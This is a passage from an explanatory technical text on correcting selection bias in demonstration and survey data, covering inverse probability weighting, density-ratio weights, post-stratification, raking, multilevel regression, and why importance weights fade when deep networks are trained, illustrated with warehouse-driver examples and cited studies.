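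Sarig and colleagues also recommend checking whether the weighted sample resembles the population. For each background variable, the analyst divides the difference between the two averages by the variable's standard deviation. The share of day drivers is 27% in the warehouse data and 60% on the roster, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations, and the weights reduce it to zero. This check covers only the variables the analyst has. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the US presidential election, partly because people who strongly disliked him were more willing to return its questionnaire. Balancing the replies by age or income would not have removed that difference.

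If the recording probability is estimated only from the recorded state, weighting by its inverse does not change the policy that cloning learns, given enough data and a flexible policy. The weight multiplies every action in a state by the same number, so the proportions of the actions stay the same.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reports the same result in a medical simulation. The simulated model predicts acute heart disease from an electrocardiogram and learns only from patients whom doctors chose to test. Testing depended on the model's input and on a second factor, and this selection made the model rank patients in the wrong order. Weights based on the input alone did not change its performance, but weights based on both factors restored a useful ranking, with a 64% chance of placing a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it.

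Weighting on a relevant variable may still remove only part of the bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, when researchers score only the problems the model answered correctly. The true rate across all problems was known to be 50.7%, while the rate for correct answers alone was about 58%. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps lowered the estimate to 56.4%, removing 23% of the gap. Estimating the probability separately for each number of steps removed 34%. The weights looked unremarkable, with a maximum of 3.83 and an effective sample size of 472, so well-behaved weights are not evidence that the correction has worked.

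### Comparing the data with a trusted sample

A third approach needs no background facts, but it does need a small set of episodes that the engineers trust. Karpoora Sundara Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, developed it for datasets in which faults or attackers have corrupted some of the episodes. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Train a classifier to tell trusted episodes from those in the main dataset, using equal numbers of each. Call its output d(τ), the probability that episode τ is from the trusted set.
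2. Give each episode in the main dataset the weight d/(1 − d), which estimates how much more common such an episode is in the trusted set. Raise any weight below 0.001 to 0.001 and cut any above 2 to 2.
3. Train the policy on the main dataset with these weights fixed.

They tested the weighted clone on four simulated robots, using 20% of the expert episodes as a trusted set. They corrupted the states, actions, rewards or transitions in 20% to 100% of the main dataset. The weighted clone kept more than 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of episodes corrupted, while ordinary cloning lost about 8 points for every additional 10% of corrupted episodes. At low levels of state corruption, weighting was sometimes 3% to 7% worse than the best alternative.

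The paper's error bound has three parts, which come from limited data, classifier mistakes and clipping. If a share α of episodes is corrupted, the upper limit on the weights adds no bias as long as it is at least 1/(1 − α). A limit of 2 therefore meets this condition only up to 50% corruption. Exceeding that level probably did little harm in the experiments at 60% or 80%, because a clean episode with a weight of 2 still counts 2,000 times as much as a corrupted one with a weight of 0.001. The results at 100% are harder to explain, because one weighted clone still scored above 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning, even though every episode's actions were corrupted and there were no clean episodes to weight more heavily.

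These experiments did not test selection bias, but the same loss would apply. The trusted set would be a random sample of the target population, for example 100 drivers whom the company records as a condition of work. Because the classifier compares whole episodes, including actions, it could in principle correct selection on the action or the outcome, which weights based on background facts cannot. At the junction, careful episodes make up 60% of the random sample and 27% of the main dataset, so they get a weight of 2.2, while shortcut episodes get 0.55. With weights limited to 2, the clone would take the shortcut 42% of the time.

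Selection bias is also harder to correct in some ways. A corrupted episode looks wrong, but every episode in a selected dataset is genuine, so the classifier has to detect that some kinds are too common. Clipping the weights also does more damage. If careful drivers had a 1% chance of entering the data, they would supply 6 episodes, each of which should have a weight of about 17. With weights limited to 2, the clone would still take the shortcut 85% of the time. And if the trusted drivers were volunteers, the weights would carry over whatever was unusual about them.

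### Users who never react

Selection also affects the reactions that companies use to train chatbots. A reward model scores replies, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Ratings are expensive to collect, so *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies reactions that users leave in passing, such as copying a reply. The paper assumes that a user copies a reply only if they like it and it is the kind of reply they act on.

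Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of chatty ones. They copy 50% of the factual answers they like, to paste into a document, but only 5% of the chatty ones they like. The copying rates are 30% and 3%, so a reward model trained to treat every uncopied reply as a failure would score factual answers ten times higher. Inverse probability weighting would count each copied factual answer twice and each copied chatty one 20 times, which gives 60% for both. But a log records only whether a user copied a reply, so the 50% and 5% are unknown.

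Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the chance y that a user likes a reply and the chance t that the user would act on it. The probability that the user liked a reply they didn't copy is then y(1 − t)/(1 − yt). In the example, this is 59% for the chatty replies and 43% for the factual ones. Training alternates between updating these probabilities and updating the estimates of y and t.

The team simulated the copying using three datasets with known ratings, so no real users took part. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

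| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| ImplicitRM without adaptive estimates of t | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The standard corrections did worse than no correction in three of the six tests. The researchers attribute the corrections' weakness to treating uncopied replies as disliked, a mistake that weights cannot fix. When the researchers trained a chatbot with the reward models, it scored 0.926 on a safety test with ImplicitRM and 0.838 with no correction.

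The method's proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, but copying data alone is not enough to determine them. If users like a reply 60% of the time and copy it 50% of the times they like it, they copy it 30% of the time overall, and swapping the two numbers gives the same rate. Separating the two probabilities requires a further assumption, and it is unclear how well the simulated results would carry over to real users. Saved game clips raise the same problem for imitation. A player may leave a moment unsaved because it was dull or because they never save anything, so an unsaved episode is not evidence of poor play.

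### Episodes cut short

People can keep or drop whole episodes, but they can also stop recording partway through, which makes later steps less likely to be recorded than earlier ones. Step 50 is recorded only if the person hasn't stopped by then, so its weight is the product of the inverse probabilities of continuing at each step. With a 5% chance of stopping at each of 50 steps, the final weight is 1/0.95⁵⁰, or about 13. With a 10% chance, it is about 194.

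Large weights do no harm within a step if they are all equal. Suppose, though, that 1,000 people have a 5% chance of stopping at each step and another 1,000 have a 10% chance. By the end, about 77 of the first group and 5 of the second are still recording. Without weights, the second group makes up 6% of the data for that step instead of half. The correct weights balance the groups, but the effective sample size of those 82 people is only 19.

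In some problems the weights don't have to multiply. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, studied policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward a policy would earn from data that other policies produced. Their estimator relies on the Bellman equation. This states that Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, equals on average the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation holds for each transition separately, so each one needs only a single weight:

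average of [ηₜ₊₁ / (1 − λₜ₊₁)] × ξₜ × [rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] = 0

Here η is 1 if the person is still in the study at the next step, and λ is the probability that they drop out just before that step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the method builds its estimate of Q from ξ, a set of functions of the state and action.

They prove that no weight is necessary if dropout is ignorable, meaning that it doesn't depend on the next state or reward once the past is known. Otherwise, the unweighted estimate can be biased, and λ is difficult to estimate because the analyst never sees the next state or reward of the people who left. The method therefore needs a shadow variable, which is related to the missing outcome but unrelated to dropout once that outcome is known. In a study of children's mental health, for instance, a teacher's willingness to submit an assessment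 may depend on what it would say. A separate report by the parents could serve as the shadow variable, because it is related to the teacher's view but probably has no further bearing on whether the teacher submits the assessment.

In a simulation with 10-step episodes, people were more likely to leave after a high reward. With 1,000 episodes, the unweighted estimate was too low by 0.61 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time, down from 90% with 500 episodes. The intervals became less reliable with more data because they narrowed around the wrong value. The two weighted estimates were off by 0.02 or less on average, and their intervals contained the true value 93% to 94% of the time. When dropout was ignorable, weighting made almost no difference.

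The team then evaluated treatment policies using intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 72% of the patients had incomplete records for the 48-hour window, mostly because they left intensive care early. Weighting raised the estimated value of the doctors' own policy only from 2.36 to 2.38, with a standard error of 0.34. The true value is unknown.

For a clearer test, they took 4,490 complete records and used an artificial dropout rule to remove the ends of some. The estimated value of the doctors' policy was 1.08 on the complete records. On the shortened data, it was 0.50 without weights and 0.99 with them. For three policies trained by reinforcement learning, the weighted estimates were also much closer to those from the complete records. The test favoured the weighting, because the dropout model used the same patient measurements as the artificial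 rule. The standard errors were large, at 0.5 to 0.8.

### What carries over to cloning

Cloning needs only states and actions from the data, while policy evaluation also needs outcomes. Suppose a patient leaves intensive care because the latest treatment worked, so the recovery is never recorded. Evaluation then misses a good outcome that should have counted in the treatment's favour. Cloning is unaffected because the last recorded state and the doctor's action are already in the data. The dropout in the simulation was non-ignorable for evaluation, but it would not have biased a clone of the simulated behaviour.

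More generally, partial episodes give unbiased estimates of the demonstrators' action probabilities if all the demonstrators follow the same policy, the recorded state contains everything that influences their actions, and stopping depends only on what has already happened. Whether an episode is still on record at a given step is then determined before the demonstrator chooses the next action, so among the episodes that reach state s, the probability of action a is still π(a|s). An appendix by Wang, Xu and colleagues makes the same distinction for dropout just before an action. Such dropout is ignorable if it depends on the state alone, but can cause bias if it depends on the action that would have followed.

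Discarding partial episodes selects episodes based on events after the recorded choices, as does deleting every session that includes a banking page, and this can introduce bias. Suppose 50 drivers take a long route and 50 take a short one, and the camera battery dies on 60% of the long trips and 10% of the short ones. The recordings include all 100 choices at the fork. If an engineer keeps only complete trips, 20 long and 45 short ones remain, and the clone takes the long route 31% of the time instead of 50%.

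Keeping the partial episodes still leaves few examples of later steps. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, tested how much the choice of steps matters when the expert's action in each state stays the same. They trained clones to control simulated robots, using steps drawn mostly from the beginnings of expert episodes or mostly from the ends. With the expert's score set to 100, ordinary cloning scored 62 on a two-legged walker with early steps and 8 with late ones. The scores were 73 and 2 for a running robot, and about 30 either way for a hopping robot. The gap probably arises because a clone has to get through the early states before it can use what it learned about later ones. If so, losing the ends of episodes is less harmful than losing the beginnings.

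Their remedy, DrilDICE, also uses weights but needs no recording probabilities. It looks for a mix of states on which the clone does badly, then trains the clone on that mix. The mix must be possible given how the environment moves from state to state, and it must stay fairly close to the data. With data mostly from late steps, the walker's score rose from 8 to 48, but the running robot's score reached only 6. The method assumes that the recorded actions are already correct in each state, so it cannot repair selection on the action.

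Partial episodes do cause bias if the demonstrators are of several types and the clone has no record of their earlier choices. Suppose 50 bold drivers take the shortcut at each of two junctions and 50 careful drivers take neither. The first shortcut crosses a loading bay, where the camera loses its connection for 80% of the bold drivers. At the second junction the data contain 50 careful drivers and 10 bold ones, so the clone takes the shortcut 17% of the time instead of 50%. Whether a recording stopped depended only on a recorded action, but that action also indicated the type of driver.

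Giving the remaining bold drivers a weight of 5 corrects this. They have to keep that weight at every later junction, even if no more cameras fail, which is why the weights multiply here but not in the Bellman equation. Adding the first choice to the clone's state would also work without any weights, because the clone could then learn what each type of driver does next.

The hardest case is when people stop recording because of what they are about to do, as with Meta's pause button. In that example, the recordings include all 80 work actions but only 10 of the 20 personal ones. Weights of 1 for work actions and 2 for personal actions would restore the true proportions. But someone who has only the recordings can't work out that the weight for personal actions should be 2.

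A shadow variable could supply the missing information. Suppose half of the 100 moments fall on days when the employee's calendar shows a medical appointment. On those days 16 of the 50 actions are personal, compared with 4 of 50 on other days. The recordings then contain 34 work and 8 personal actions from appointment days, and 46 and 2 from the others. The log of pauses shows that there were 50 moments of each kind. If x is the weight for work actions and y the weight for personal ones, then

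34x + 8y = 50 and 46x + 2y = 50

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 2. This is a small version of the equation that Wang, Xu and colleagues use to estimate dropout, although nobody appears to have tried it on demonstrations. The method assumes that the appointment affects pausing only through what the employee does next. If people with an appointment are also quicker to pause during ordinary work, the equations give the wrong weights, and the error could not be detected from the recordings. When the choice of shadow variable is uncertain, Wang, Xu and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with different choices to see how much the answer changes.

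## Post-stratification to a known population

An analyst who cannot estimate anyone's recording probability may still know what the whole population looks like. A warehouse has a staff roster, and a census counts the adults in each state. Post-stratification, an old method from survey sampling, uses such counts to correct the data. The analyst divides the contributors into groups and gives every episode from group g the weight

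w_g = P_g / S_g

where P_g is the group's share of the population and S_g is its share of the data.

In the warehouse, the day drivers, who are all careful, make up 60% of the roster but 27% of the data. The night drivers, who all take the shortcut, make up 40% of the roster but 73% of the data. Dividing each group's roster share by its data share gives weights of 2.2 for day drivers and 0.55 for night drivers, the same as those from the trusted random sample in the previous section. Training with these weights brings the clone's shortcut rate back to 40%.

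These weights have a ratio of 4 to 1, the same as the inverse probability weights of 10 and 2.5, but the analyst needed only the roster to calculate them. The methods agree because comparing 600 day drivers on the roster with 60 in the data amounts to estimating that 10% of them took part. Post-stratification also corrects for chance variation in how many drivers from each group take part. If 66 careful drivers had agreed instead of 60, weights of 10 and 2.5 would put the careful share at 62%, while weights recalculated from the roster would keep it at 60%.

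As with inverse probability weighting, selection must be ignorable within each group, and every group must include some episodes. Narrower groups are less likely to mix people who behave differently, but more likely to contain no demonstrators.

### Matching several characteristics

Weighting on several characteristics at once requires the population share of every combination, such as new drivers on the night shift. Sarig and colleagues point out that analysts often know only the total for each characteristic. Raking uses those totals to adjust the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them match.

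Suppose a company knows that 60% of its drivers work days and that 30% are new, but not how many of the new drivers work nights. The table shows the steps of the procedure for 100 recorded drivers.

| Group | Recorded | After matching shift | After matching experience | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, new | 10 | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Day, experienced | 20 | 40 | 49 | 47 |
| Night, new | 40 | 23 | 16 | 17 |
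| Night, experienced | 30 | 17 | 21 | 23 |

Matching experience pushes the day share up from 60% to 63%, so the procedure has to adjust for shift again. After a few more rounds, both totals are right. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, show that raking finds the most even weights that match the totals, as measured by entropy. Their own method also lets the analyst limit the weights, for instance to between half and twice the ordinary weight, and accept a range for a share, such as 49% to 51%. It can also pick a fixed number of equally weighted records that match the population as closely as possible, which would suit a team that wants a smaller dataset.

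Raking can still get the combinations wrong. If 25 in every 100 of the company's drivers are new and work nights, the final column has too few of them, even though both totals are correct. If only those drivers take the shortcut, a clone trained with the raked weights takes it 17% of the time instead of 25%. That is still closer to the correct figure than the 40% in the unweighted data.

### A poll of Xbox players

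When the groups are too small to give reliable averages, analysts can use multilevel regression with post-stratification. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues applied it in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* to a poll that ran on the Xbox gaming platform for 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Nearly 346,000 people took part, but 93% were male, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19%. The raw answers suggested that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win in a landslide.

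The team divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This gave 176,256 groups with an average of about two respondents each, so many groups must have had none. The team therefore used a regression to estimate support for Barack Obama in each group from a baseline plus one adjustment for the group's age band, one for its state and so on. The model pulls adjustments with little data behind them towards zero. The estimate for a group with few or no respondents comes mostly from people who share its age, state or party.

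The team then averaged the group estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the electorate in the 2008 exit poll. The estimate on the day before the election differed from the actual vote by 0.6 percentage points. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, whom the Xbox sample barely covered, the estimate was 49.5% for Obama, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

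The choice of characteristics probably explains much of this success. Party and previous vote strongly predict how someone will vote, and party also affects who answers polls. Using the same Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, and little from people changing their minds. This became clear when they adjusted for party affiliation as well as demographics. Andrew Gelman, who worked on both studies, says that supporters of a candidate who is doing well are more likely to respond.

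The regression step is also useful for data about AI systems. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applies a related statistical model to people's choices between language models. If young Asian Democrats prefer one language model, their age, ethnicity or politics could be the reason, and the regression uses everyone else's choices to separate the effects of the three.

### Vaccine surveys that weighting did not fix

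In the spring of 2021, two large surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks. Both surveys weighted their responses, but both overestimated the vaccination rate. By late May, according to Harvard (2021), the Facebook survey's estimate was 70%, while official records showed 53%. The Household Pulse estimate was 14 points too high.

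Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, use a formula that splits the error of an unweighted average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the data and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The data defect correlation, ρ, measures how strongly being in the data correlates with the answer. In the warehouse, ρ is 0.355, and 0.355 × 1.88 × 0.49 gives the 33-point error (73% instead of 40%).

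Random sampling makes ρ about as small as 1/√N, which cancels the population size and leaves the usual error of roughly σ/√n. Under self-selection, ρ need not shrink as N grows. With 250,000 respondents out of 250 million adults, a correlation of just 0.005 produces an error of about 8 percentage points when half the population is vaccinated, which is the typical error of a random sample of 40 people. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. This figure accounts for bias as well as noise, unlike the effective sample size in the previous section.

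The surveys' weights left out characteristics related to vaccination. The Facebook survey weighted on age and gender but not on education or race. Even after weighting, its sample underrepresented people without a four-year degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. The Household Pulse weighted on education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still more than 10 points too high. The researchers suggest politics and rural residence as possible causes, since neither survey weighted on them.

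A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round, yet its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access. The researchers reweighted one of its March rounds using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period, so recruitment explains most of the difference between the two surveys.

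*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India. A weighted survey with about 25,000 respondents missed the official vaccination rate by 37 points on average, and a survey with about 2,700 missed it by 14. Small surveys are not reliably accurate, though. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 points across 34 German surveys.

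### Copying the annotations of under-represented people

Unlike polls, annotation studies are used to train models. Annotators label examples, and a model learns to predict their labels. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied post-stratification to such labels in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* by copying those from under-represented groups.

The researchers imagined a population split equally between type A people, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and type B people, who are more likely to. They started from 3,000 real tweets and the share of 12 annotators who had called each one offensive. They lowered that share by a fixed amount for type A and raised it by the same amount for type B, trying amounts from 5 to 30 percentage points, and then drew simulated labels.

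A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each of types A and B. An unbalanced one had six from type A and three from type B, so type A labels were weighted 0.75 and type B labels 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which is equivalent to adding one extra copy of every type B label. In the warehouse, the 4-to-1 ratio would mean adding three extra copies of every careful episode.

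The team trained the language model RoBERTa on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the original annotators' shares. With unbalanced labels, the gap grew as the two types differed more. With the copied labels, the gap stayed about as small as with representative data. But the F1 score, which measures accuracy on yes-or-no answers, was similar for all the datasets. In imitation, this correction would therefore matter most for a policy that samples its actions from its predicted probabilities.

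Copying brought no clear benefit for hate speech, which annotators reported much less often, but it seemed to help on the tweets where annotators were most divided. The simulation also favoured the method, because every annotator was either type A or type B, and type explained all the differences between annotators. Every annotator labelled the same tweets, whereas a demonstrator's actions affect which situations come next. The experiment therefore supports reweighting what people do in a given state, but does not test weights over a whole episode.

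### Ratings that only some users leave

Companies often judge a chatbot by its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but most users don't leave a rating, and unhappy users are more likely to leave one. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether grouping conversations by topic can correct this bias.

They took 20,000 chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored and counted the 62.5% that scored at least 7 out of 10 as good. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics and discarded the 49% of replies that fitted none. They then simulated users who rated only some replies, at a rate that varied by topic. Within each topic, the simulated users were also more likely to rate a bad reply than a good one, by a factor that varied up to a set maximum. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true share of good replies, in percentage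 points.

| Maximum factor for bad replies | Average of the ratings | Weighted by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results start at 2.5 points. Weighting by topic worked almost perfectly when users were equally willing to rate good and bad replies. When they weren't, it removed only about a quarter of the error, because most of the selection happened within topics.

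More flexible models did not solve the problem, because the ratings alone do not determine how many replies were good. Suppose 1,000 replies on one topic receive 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. This could happen if 800 replies were good and users rated 5% of those and 30% of the 200 bad ones. It could also happen if 400 were good and users rated 10% of all replies. Each topic has three unknowns (the share of good replies and the rates at which users rate good and bad replies), but the log contains only two counts.

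The informed model assumes that users rate around 7% of good replies and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, but lets both figures vary. At exactly those rates, 40 thumbs up would suggest 571 good replies and 60 thumbs down would suggest 343 bad ones, so about 62% would be good. With a maximum factor of 10, four models without these assumed rates were off by 22 to 33 points.

The test gave the informed model an advantage, because the simulation's response rates for good replies also averaged 7%. When users did not favour either kind of reply, the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there and did worse than the plain average. Its estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval that ran from 38% to 72% for a factor of 10.

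A standard check of how well each model predicts held-out data could not identify the better model either, because the topic-weighted model scored almost as well as the informed one while missing the true share by 26 points. For demonstrations, the equivalent unknown is how much more willing people are to record some behaviours than others.

### Choosing groups for demonstrations

Grouping people by a characteristic removes bias only if the characteristic relates both to who enters the data and to what people do. Eckman and colleagues advise choosing such characteristics before collecting data, because annotators have to supply the information. A characteristic that affects only who enters the data makes the weights less even, which reduces the effective sample size without removing bias.

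Demonstrations are easy to group by task and situation, but the recorded state usually includes both already, so weighting by them does not change which actions the clone learns. Tagor and colleagues prove the related result that reweighting states cannot remove the bias from a hidden cause of the demonstrator's actions. Task weights are still useful when the recordings contain too few examples of a common task.

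The tool a person uses is often more informative than their demographics. People who use a screen reader work through a form differently from people who use a mouse, and software logs usually show which tool was used. Experience is also a good candidate, since the experts and novices in the mug-in-box study produced different policies. Demographic shares are the easiest to find, but age or gender may not predict much about how someone drives a cart. If careful and bold drivers have the same mix of ages, weighting by age leaves the clone's shortcut rate at 73%.

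The Xbox poll's use of the 2008 vote suggests weighting on a variable closer to the behaviour itself. For example, an office might know from software logs that 30% of its staff regularly use keyboard shortcuts, but have full recordings of only a few volunteers. Weighting the volunteers to match that 30% would correct the data directly for shortcut use, and for any other habits that go with it.

### Where the population shares come from

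Rosters and workforce statistics count people, while deployment logs count sessions or tasks, and the choice can change the weights. Suppose accountants are half of a company's staff but produce 80% of its spreadsheet sessions, and the training data contain equal numbers of sessions from accountants and from others. Both groups get a weight of 1 if the data are matched to the staff, but matching to the sessions gives accountants 1.6 and everyone else 0.4. The staff figures suit a policy that should represent the average employee, and the session figures suit one that should represent the average session.

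Deployment logs can also mislead. If an assistant handles immigration forms badly, users will stop asking it to fill them in, and the logs will contain few such requests even if many people need the help. Population shares go out of date, too. The Xbox team used exit-poll figures that were four years old and acknowledged that this put their forecast at a disadvantage.

A large study of American driving collected data much as a robotics company might. According to *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*, the study recorded more than 5.5 million trips, but by only 3,542 drivers at six sites. *Robust and Efficient Bayesian Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) reports that the organisers first phoned people at random from a pool of 17,000 volunteers, then turned to open recruitment after little success and with a limited budget. They also recruited extra drivers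 from the youngest and oldest age groups, who crash more often.

*Robust Bayesian Inference for Big Data* (2021) adjusts these recordings using a national travel survey with a random sample. It estimates facts about driving and does not train a policy, but it shows that a separate survey can supply the population figures needed to adjust recorded behaviour. The drivers also took tests of vision, personality and driving knowledge, but those results could improve the weights only if the analyst had the same information about the wider population.

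### Groups with no episodes

If a group has no episodes, its weight is undefined because the formula divides by the group's share of the data, which is zero. The simplest remedy is to merge the group with a similar one. A warehouse with no recordings of weekend drivers could count them as night drivers, but this assumes that the two groups drive alike.

Multilevel regression makes a more detailed guess. Suppose 10% of experienced day drivers take the shortcut, 20% of new day drivers do, and 50% of experienced night drivers do, but nobody recorded a new night driver. During the day, being new multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut by 2.25. Applying the same factor at night gives an estimate of 69% for new night drivers. If supervisors ride with every newcomer at night, the real rate might be close to zero, and the recordings would not show that the estimate was wrong.

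A policy could use the same idea. Engineers would give the network each demonstrator's group as an extra input during training, so that it can use data from the other groups to learn about those with few episodes. At the start of each run, the system would pick a group at random, with probability equal to its population share, and keep it until the end. If the groups capture differences in style, this would also stop the policy from mixing a careful driver's choices with a bold driver's in one run, which weights alone cannot do. This is an inference from survey practice, and the polling results do not show how well a neural network would predict the behavior of a group missing from the data.

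People in the data can sometimes provide information about people outside it. In *Using an online sample to estimate the size of an offline population*, Feehan and Cobb (2019) asked Facebook users in five countries about people they had recently eaten with or spoken to, and used the answers to estimate how many people were online. Recorded drivers could report whether their unrecorded colleagues take the shortcut. Their answers could correct the shortcut rate but would not supply the steering movements a clone needs. If nothing can fill the gap, developers can narrow the target population and say that the policy does not represent the missing group.

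### Differences inside a group

The warehouse correction worked because shift and driving style matched perfectly. Suppose instead that 120 of the 600 day drivers and 280 of the 400 night drivers take the shortcut. Overall, 40% of drivers still take the shortcut, and careful drivers still have a 10% chance of entering the data, while the rest have a 40% chance.

| Shift | Careful drivers recorded | Shortcut-takers recorded | Shortcut rate in data | True rate |
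|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 48 | 48 | 50% | 20% |
| Night | 12 | 112 | 90% | 70% |

Weighting by shift gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90%, or 66%. The unweighted rate is 73%, so the correction removes only about a fifth of the error. The weighted data match the roster's 60% day drivers and 40% night drivers, so comparing shift proportions would not reveal the remaining error.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest repeating the analysis with finer groups, since an estimate that keeps changing suggests the original groups were too broad. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that the groups were fine enough, because splitting each shift by age would leave the 66% unchanged if age has nothing to do with caution. A count from outside the recordings is a stronger check. If a sensor at the loading bay registers 400 crossings by the 1,000 drivers, the weighted data are wrong by 26 points, even if they match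 the roster.

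## What weights do when a neural network is trained

A clone trained with correct weights can still take the shortcut 73% of the time. Weights make some errors count more in the loss than others, which changes how a policy trades one kind of error against another. A network large enough to fit every training example doesn't need to make this tradeoff, because it can bring the loss close to zero under any weights.

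### Weights that fade during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They multiplied the loss on one class by a fixed weight, in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the network label more test images as dogs. The effect faded over 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and for most ratios the final predictions were indistinguishable from those of an unweighted network.

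The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, while networks with the same weights but different random starting values agreed 78% of the time. Each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which probably raised the 82% figure a little.

The effect of the weights can fade slowly. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. A short training run may therefore end while the weights still affect the predictions.

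To see why the effect fades, suppose the network scores the right answer higher than the wrong one by a margin m. The log loss is then roughly e⁻ᵐ. Giving an example a weight of 10 changes its loss as much as cutting its margin by log 10, or about 2.3. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores, which widens the margins. By the time the margins reach 100, a shift of 2.3 hardly moves the boundary.

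Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the weights affect only how quickly a linear classifier approaches its final solution. That solution is the boundary with the widest gap on either side, whatever the weights. If the classes overlap, the weights help determine the final solution.

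In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first without weights, where R is the ratio of common to rare examples. When R is 10, that is about 3.2 times as long. Weights keep the factor below 1.42 for any R, but the model reaches the same final solution with or without them.

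*Contextures* (2025) extends the negative result to weights that change during training, and concludes that weighted and unweighted training produce models too similar for weighting to help. Squared error illustrates the basic reason, since a network that reproduces every recorded steering angle exactly has a total error of zero whatever the weights.

### Restoring the effect of weights

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Another is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters that stops the scores from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, it restored some of the weights' effect, but the size of the correction depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights. An engineer who calculates a weight of 4 from a staff roster has no obvious way to choose the penalty that gives that weight its intended effect. Dropout, which switches off random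 parts of the network during training, did not restore any of the weights' effect.

The remedies are also unreliable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiments and found that the effect of weighting faded in the same way. On a dataset with unequal classes, weighting helped traditional models but made no visible difference to deep networks.

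A third approach changes the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that larger models respond less to weights, and that a loss which adjusts the network's scores for each class can overcome this. The same idea suggests a way to correct a clone after training. At the warehouse junction, the unweighted clone's odds for the shortcut are 8 to 3. Dividing them by 4, the ratio between the recording probabilities, gives 2 to 3, which is the correct 40%. This only works if the clone's probabilities are accurate. If it has memorised its data and gives the shortcut odds of a million to one, dividing by 4 still leaves odds of 250,000 to one.

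In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, deleting part of one class made the network favour the other, and weighting the loss did not undo this. A network cannot memorise an example that has been deleted. In the warehouse, randomly dropping 120 of the 160 shortcut episodes would leave 60 careful ones and 40 shortcuts, but this total of 100 is smaller than the weighted data's effective sample size of 143.

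### Conflicting actions in the same state

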